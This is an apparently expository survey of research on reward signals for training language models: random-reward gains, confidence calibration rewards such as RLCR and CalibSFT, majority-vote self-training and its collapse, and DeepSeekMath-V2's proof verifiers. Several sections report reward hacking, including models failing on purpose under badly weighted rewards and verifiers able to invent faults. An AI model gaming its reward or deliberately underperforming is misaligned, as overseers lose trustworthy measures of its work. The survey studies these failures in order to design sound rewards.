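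Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already good at the problems in question. Trained with random rewards and no clipping, a version of Llama distilled from a stronger model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training broke down. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although it may have been trained on the same test problems. When the researchers trained models on hard past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores fluctuated without clear improvement, while two stronger models improved.

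This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen. However, the researchers acknowledge that both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so contamination is still possible.

Their mathematical argument also explains less than they claim. They calculate how much credit correct answers lose when rewards are random. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 for 8 correct answers out of 16 and 1.75 for 14 out of 16. But this is all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so in both cases correct answers get no credit on average. The calculation can explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve.

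The three explanations are compatible. Contamination and useful habits explain what a model already has that training can bring out, and clipping might explain how uninformative rewards bring it out. The evidence for memorised problems and for the coding habit is solid, but the role of clipping is unsettled.

### What a reported gain needs to rule out

Part of a gain may come from underestimating the untrained model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group as "Spurious Rewards", reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore recommend that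 a trained model at least beat its untrained version when that version is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step.

A second control is to repeat the training with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone. On MATH-500, training with true rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference is a better first estimate of what the correct verdicts contributed than the full gain. Several runs are necessary because random rewards can raise or lower a score by chance.

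Results from one model family are weak evidence about a training method. Shao and colleagues retested two published techniques, one that trains a model on its own majority-vote answers and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for other models. Tests of a method should include at least one model family that doesn't improve under random rewards.

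The test problems should be newer than the model's training data or generated by a program. Where that isn't possible, an easy way to detect memorisation is to give the model only the first part of each problem and check whether it can recite the rest, as Wu and colleagues did. A model that can't may still have seen a paraphrase of the problem.

To claim that training added a new ability, researchers need to measure pass@k at large k as well, and have someone read the reasoning behind the rare successes. They should also draw a second large sample from the base model. If the base model solves a problem only in the second sample, the first sample alone would have made a trained model's success on that problem look like a new ability.

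## Can supervision teach a model to know when it is right?

Some of a model's answers will be wrong however accurate it becomes, and the wrong answers usually read just like the right ones. If the model gives each answer a probability of being correct, such as "6, 90% sure", users can decide which answers to rely on.

### Calibration and discrimination

Useful confidence needs both calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, and *discrimination*, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate, so its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

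The following invented example compares three models that each get 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 99% on easy questions, 95% on hard ones | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Researchers compute the *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into groups, usually ten, by stated confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, weighted by group size. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination. The Brier score reflects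 both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better.

A developer with enough checked answers could easily fix the third model by replacing its "95%" with 30% and its "99%" with 90%, which would turn it into the second model. Replacing numbers this way would not help the first model, because it gives every answer the same number.

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied both qualities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. To get labels for this training, they had the model answer each question many times and checked the answers against a key. The models predicted well on questions like those in training, but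 this ability carried over only partly to other kinds of question, where calibration suffered.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the supervisor gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores higher on average than abstaining.

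Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers trains a model to guess rather than abstain. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, of which two are lucky guesses, five are wrong guesses and one is an abstention. The abstention gets the same advantage as the wrong guesses, −0.58, so training makes it less likely. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so claiming to be certain doesn't lower it.

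Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. The first half of their argument concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors, because the share that appear only once indicates how many others never appeared. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

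After pretraining, developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

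p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 1, the guess with a 30% chance has an expected score of −0.4, so abstaining is better. If a test doesn't state its penalty, no single policy is best, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty.

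In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*, the same researchers tested the proposal on four leading models from different companies. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (Where wrong answers cost nothing, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer and did not abstain.)

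This experiment shows that scoring rules can change which methods look worth adopting, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from the old rules. It also shows that stating the penalty isn't enough to stop models from guessing too often. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

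### A reward for honest confidence

A penalty teaches a model to answer or abstain at a particular threshold. A stated probability is more flexible, because each user can choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state one using a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

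reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so a model earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly. It then earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% earns 0.09 on average, while one that claims 90% earns −0.27.

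The correctness term is essential. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, an honest model with probability p of being right would receive −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 when p is 30%. It could get 0 instead by writing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Deliberately failing would therefore score higher on every question that the model was not certain to get right or wrong.

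Keeping the correctness term but doubling the weight of the Brier score creates a milder version of the same problem. An honest model then earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This expected reward is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below one half, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing the harder questions. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while deliberate failure gets 0. Under RLCR, an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than deliberate failure, unless the model has no chance of answering correctly.

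### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They left out one of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

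| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

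The model trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Together, these results mean that it claimed near certainty for almost every answer. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

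That calibration figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always stated 62% confidence would have had no calibration error. Such a model's Brier score would have been about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned something about individual answers, though it still often gives a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one.

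On the other sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, but its stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on these sets worse than before training, which supports the argument about guessing.

On mathematics, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. Using a second model to judge confidence gave equally good calibration and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, but it requires a developer to train and run two large models.

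RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To find out whether the analysis or the reward mattered more, Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

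### Confidence rewards that can be gamed

Many other formulas also reward a model most for reporting its confidence honestly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which of them a model can exploit by failing on purpose, a form of reward hacking. Such a formula can't be exploited this way if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence.

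RLCR only just passes this test, since a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier score were doubled, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one would still earn 0, so the reward would fail the test. RLCR therefore gives the Brier score the greatest weight it can have without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose that stating 70% confidence means answering in every quiz whose threshold is below 70%. If the examiner picks the threshold at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones in a certain proportion, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average score is the *Brier-log hybrid*, which also passes the test. It gives c for a right answer at confidence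 c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, with a range of rewards. The table shows its accuracy on parts of three question sets. Two are in mathematics, and the third uses HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed, as in the RLCR experiment.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
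|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With the Brier score alone, the model learned to fail on nearly everything. With the doubled score, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it was giving up on questions it had little chance of getting right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty did more damage on these questions, which also fits the theory, because under that penalty failing on purpose has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance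 of success is below about 65%.

But an incentive to fail doesn't always make a model fail. The doubled Brier score hardly affected accuracy on hard BigMath problems, although the model solved fewer than a third of them. Tan and colleagues don't establish when this kind of gaming appears.

A reward that in theory can't be gamed may also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under such rewards as largely similar to accuracy when only correctness is rewarded, but with the Brier-log hybrid, accuracy on medium DeepMath problems fell from 39.4% to 22.6%.

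One possible reason is that the guarantee assumes honest confidence, while models start out overconfident. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but claims 95%. Its average reward is −0.14 under RLCR and −0.85 under the hybrid, while a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under both. Until the model learns to state lower confidence, it can gain by deliberately giving such an answer, and it gains much more under the hybrid.

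### Confidence that stays high

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three models before confidence training. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

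This makes overconfidence hard to correct. If each response has a 5% chance of stating a confidence below 50%, two thirds of groups of eight responses contain none below 50%, so training can't compare high confidence with low in those groups. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for any confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it. A rare level is therefore reinforced only weakly, even when it would earn far more reward.

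Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few high values until they matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from MATH-500 to Minerva, a harder set, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. It has three parts:

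1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program checks the answers. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome, 1 or 0.
2. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model practises the whole range. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
3. The model learns to state the target confidence on all the selected responses, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct ones.

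Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time, and its correct responses get a confidence target of 65% while its wrong ones get 15%. The average target is still 30%, so a model that can't tell its correct responses from its wrong ones does best by always stating 30%. If it can tell them apart, the targets teach it to state higher confidence in the correct ones.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR reduced the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on eight mathematics sets and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight sets of other questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the mathematics sets and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other sets. Accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points on both groups. CalibSFT also improved all three measures for four other methods of training confidence, so its benefit doesn't depend on the RLCR formula.

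Neither stage was enough by itself. CalibSFT alone lowered the model's AUROC on questions outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 0.66.

Damani and colleagues had also tried training on examples before RLCR, using 500 questions and uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. CalibSFT uses the model's own responses instead of another model's, which may be why it avoided this loss.

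### Using stated confidence

The simplest use of a model's confidence is to abstain when it is low. In the invented example at the start of this section, if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering all 100 questions scores 60 − 120 = −60. The second model can choose to answer just the 50 questions on which it is 90% sure, which scores 45 − 15 = 30. The model that always states 60% is equally well calibrated, but it can only answer everything or nothing.

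A developer can also let a cheaper model answer the questions it is confident about and send the rest to a larger one. This again depends on discrimination, since the cheaper model's confidence has to be lower on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT helped with both abstaining and routing.

A model's stated confidence can also improve answer selection without a separate supervisor. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than either an ordinary majority vote or picking the single most confident answer.

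Another use is to stop reasoning early, since models often continue long after they have settled on an answer. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at many points, had it give an answer, and measured its confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. One model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 95%, although further reasoning rarely improved an answer it was already confident in.

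Stopping a model's reasoning when its confidence is high can reduce its accuracy. With DEER, an existing method that does this, Qwen3-4B wrote 55% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.4% to 49.8%. Hosseini and colleagues instead used a method they call ConfSFT, which trains models to predict their own confidence partway through a solution, then lets them answer questions in the ordinary way. Across four models, average response length fell by 10% to 19%, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Training on shuffled confidence labels had less effect or none, so the content of the labels mattered.

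ConfSFT takes its labels from the model's own token probabilities rather than from an answer key. These probabilities tend to be higher for right answers but are not calibrated. A rough ranking of answers by probability may be enough to decide whether more reasoning is worthwhile, but a doctor or lawyer deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the probability itself to be accurate.

A model's confidence still matches its accuracy poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Even after CalibSFT and RLCR, the average gap between the two outside mathematics was 18 percentage points. Confidence levels can also be inconsistent with each other. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to new kinds of question that had only one correct answer, the model's confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

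Calibration also depends on the supervisor, because the model learns how likely the supervisor is to accept its answer. Take the supervisor from the first section, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, this supervisor accepts 27% of its answers, so the model earns the most reward by stating 27% confidence. Rejecting correct answers can have the opposite effect. The HotpotQA experiment with RLCR counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, so a model that often phrased correct answers differently would have learned to understate its confidence.

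## Can a model supervise itself?

Most of the supervisors described so far relied on something outside the generator, such as an answer key, tests or people's judgements. These cost money to produce, and for unsolved problems no answer key exists. Researchers have therefore tried to let a model supervise itself, either by judging its own answers or by treating agreement among them as a sign of correctness. This could work if a model is better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

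### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can gain by judging its own answers. The model answers each question many times and discards the answers it judges wrong. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model judged its own answers as accurately as the supervisor in the first section's invented example, filtering would raise accuracy from 60% to 87%, a gap of 27 percentage points.

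For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the earlier formula for precision gives

gap = p(1 − p) × J / A

Here A is the share of its answers that the model accepts, and J is one minus the sum of its two error rates. The gap is zero if J is zero, that is, when the model accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. It is also zero if the model always or never answers the question correctly, because a filter then has nothing to separate.

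Self-training depends on this gap. A model trained on the answers it has accepted becomes about as accurate as those answers. If the gap is zero, the accepted answers contain the same share of mistakes as the rest, and training on them doesn't change the model's accuracy. Song and colleagues saw two models improve by more than the gap after one round of training, but they traced the extra gain to better compliance with the required answer format.

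They measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models, with 128 answers to each question. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap, and the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing used in pretraining. Two other tasks gave more surprising results, shown here for two sizes of Qwen-2, with gaps in percentage points:

| | Accuracy, 7B | Gap, 7B | Accuracy, 72B | Gap, 72B |
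|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 29.1% | 0.8 | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 2.1% | −0.1 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, even the large model gained almost nothing, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. The smaller model also gained nothing on Sudoku, even though a Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. It seems to have lacked the skill to check solutions, so a model isn't always better at checking answers than at producing them, even when checking is easier in theory.

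The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and training on GSM8K. It fell at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each round removes only the mistakes the model can recognise. The share of problems the models solved at least once in many attempts also fell, possibly because they rejected correct answers that they rarely produced.

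### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also supervise itself without judging anything. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and applied ordinary reinforcement learning. TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", so called because the model trains on the test questions without their answers.

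Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can work even when that answer is wrong, because many of the rewards can still be correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 6, and the model's eight attempts give 96, 96, 48, 24, 12, 6, 3 and 2. The label is 96, the most common answer, so the two attempts that gave 96 wrongly earn 1 and the one that gave 6 wrongly earns 0. The other five attempts correctly earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are right.

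At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. All the incorrect rewards came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so even on those questions only about 13% of rewards were incorrect (0.08 / 0.63). The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up 16.6% of attempts on average. Most wrong answers therefore didn't match the wrong label and were still correctly marked wrong.

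The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Before training, the model solved only 12.9% of AIME problems per attempt, so a supervisor that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time. The errors are also concentrated where they do harm, because on a question with a wrong label, every reward goes to a wrong answer and GRPO gives those few rewarded attempts a large advantage. The method therefore works only if the model learns enough from questions with correct labels to outweigh the harm from wrong labels.

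In these experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA's science questions. A smaller Qwen model, trained on another competition set, finished more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. Fixed labels from the original model could hardly have produced that gain, but the labels improved along with the model.

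Part of the gain probably wasn't new mathematical skill. Qwen may have memorised some of these problems, as Wu and colleagues found for MATH-500. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of middle difficulty, which suggests that something other than mathematics was lowering its score. Its responses to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, so it may mainly have learned to stop and state its answer. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

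### Why longer training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why majority voting eventually stops working. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, the odds of the leading answer would grow by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula. Each step of actual training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, the most common answer's share of attempts rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps on all four problems they followed.

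Other methods reward the model's certainty instead of counting votes. One such reward, *self-certainty*, measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, averaged over the response. Unlike the training of stated confidence in the previous section, this method doesn't check certainty against a verdict. He et al. argue that all these rewards make a model more committed to what it already prefers. They used a certainty reward to train a model on each of 25 problems separately. Its default answer changed from wrong to right in only two cases and from right to wrong in one.

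On about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority-vote rewards at first improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base as much as true rewards did, but then its accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic supervision, reports that in one of these majority-vote runs the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. It also cites a run by other researchers in which the model's accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

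He et al. tested five rewards across many training settings. Performance eventually declined in nearly all of them, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

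Over 600 steps, the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, perhaps because a small set changes the model less. Next, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on two competitions. Almost none of the labels were correct, so the model can't have learned this from correct labels. As with random rewards, training probably strengthened useful habits that the model already had.

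Average accuracy can hide damage that occurs before a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which majority-vote training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the model and only 0.7% newly solvable, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

How long a model can supervise itself before its rewards become unreliable depends partly on its earlier training. With majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while that of a version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above 0.8. R1 had learned largely from answer keys, so outside labels probably contributed to this stability.

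He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true rewards. Across seven models, later collapse correlated with larger gains, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test requires an answer key, although they say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%. Developers who train on a model's own rewards without any labels also can't tell from the reward when to stop, because it keeps rising through the collapse.

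### How a few outside checks help

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. According to Gupta and Joshi, the majority answer in this study was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. To break the cycle, the paper uses a software tool to check answers and gives those that pass more weight in the vote.

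Gupta and Joshi summarise three kinds of outside check:

- **Formal proof.** One method required a proof of the majority answer that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. For one model, its average over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers.
- **Labels for some problems.** Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when a method chose which problems to label, but not when the choice was random.
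- **Weighted votes.** Extra weight for answers that passed the tool check beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct. Discarding every answer that failed the same check made results worse.

The second result makes sense because labeling a question doesn't help when the vote is already right. On a set like MATH-500, labeling questions at random would correct the vote only about a quarter of the time. The third result is less obvious, but a check that mostly approves wrong answers can still help if the answers it approves are correct more often than the ones it rejects. Using the check as a filter would also remove many correct answers.

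Without an outside signal, a method can only train more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods that stabilise training in this general way delay collapse but can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

Self-judging may keep working for longer than voting when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, when the model began finding wrong answers that its own check accepted, then recovered as the model learned to solve the puzzles. The accuracy of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model improved with only one of the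 two checking prompts they tried.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs are hard to judge with an answer key or a majority vote because they have no short final answer to compare or count. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and judge proofs. Before that, when their generator was asked to do both in one response, it tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

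The developers collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, and an existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a score. If it used the required format, its reward was

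1 − |its score − the expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its third step was false. A verifier that also gave 0, but objected to a correct fifth step, would earn the full reward. It could therefore learn to invent faults, and a generator that tried to repair them would be changing correct steps.

To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and the developers used those scores to train a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*. It judges whether the faults in a criticism exist and whether they justify the score. The developers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault received little or no reward. The average quality of the first verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs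 remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the first verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may reflect criticisms that merely look convincing.

The generator writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof. Its reward, if the format is right, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score is high if the generator's own score for the proof agrees with the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. If the meta-verifier finds no problem with the assessment's reasoning, the possible rewards for a fully correct or fatally flawed proof are:

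| Proof, according to the verifier | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 1 | 0 |

If a proof has probability p of being correct, claiming success earns p on average and admitting failure earns 0.24 + 0.52p, so claiming success is better only when p is above one half. The generator also can't gain by failing on purpose, because admitting failure after an honest attempt earns at least 0.24 on average. The best way to raise the reward is to find and repair faults before finishing.

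As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder for the verifier and for people to find. The developers therefore automated the labelling of new proofs in three steps:

1. The verifier writes many independent assessments of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines every assessment that reports a fault, several times over, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the fault is real.
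3. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The developers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement. If the verifier misses a flaw every time, the proof gets the label 1, and further training teaches the verifier to accept the flaw.

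### Who graded the results

Experts graded the main contest results. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four and earned partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. It beat DeepMind's own gold-medal system on the easier half and came fairly close to it on the harder half.

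These contest results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each, or 4,096 assessments before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments.

DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier scored two other sets of results. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, it rated the model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject. This comparison is weak evidence, because only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy that verifier. The verifier also scored proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, and the scores rose as the model revised its work. The improvement is plausible, but its measured size depends on a grader that shares the generator's training.

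### The systems that followed

Several groups built on this design in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists two of the resulting systems, Aletheia and Nemotron-Cascade 2. Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has separate components for writing, checking and revising proofs, and applies them to research-level mathematics. With Nemotron-Cascade 2, its developers showed that fairly small models can approach the best open ones at writing proofs. *FABSVer* (2026) trains a model to solve a problem and check the solution in a single pass. It reports that the model goes through an early "free-riding" stage before it really learns to check.

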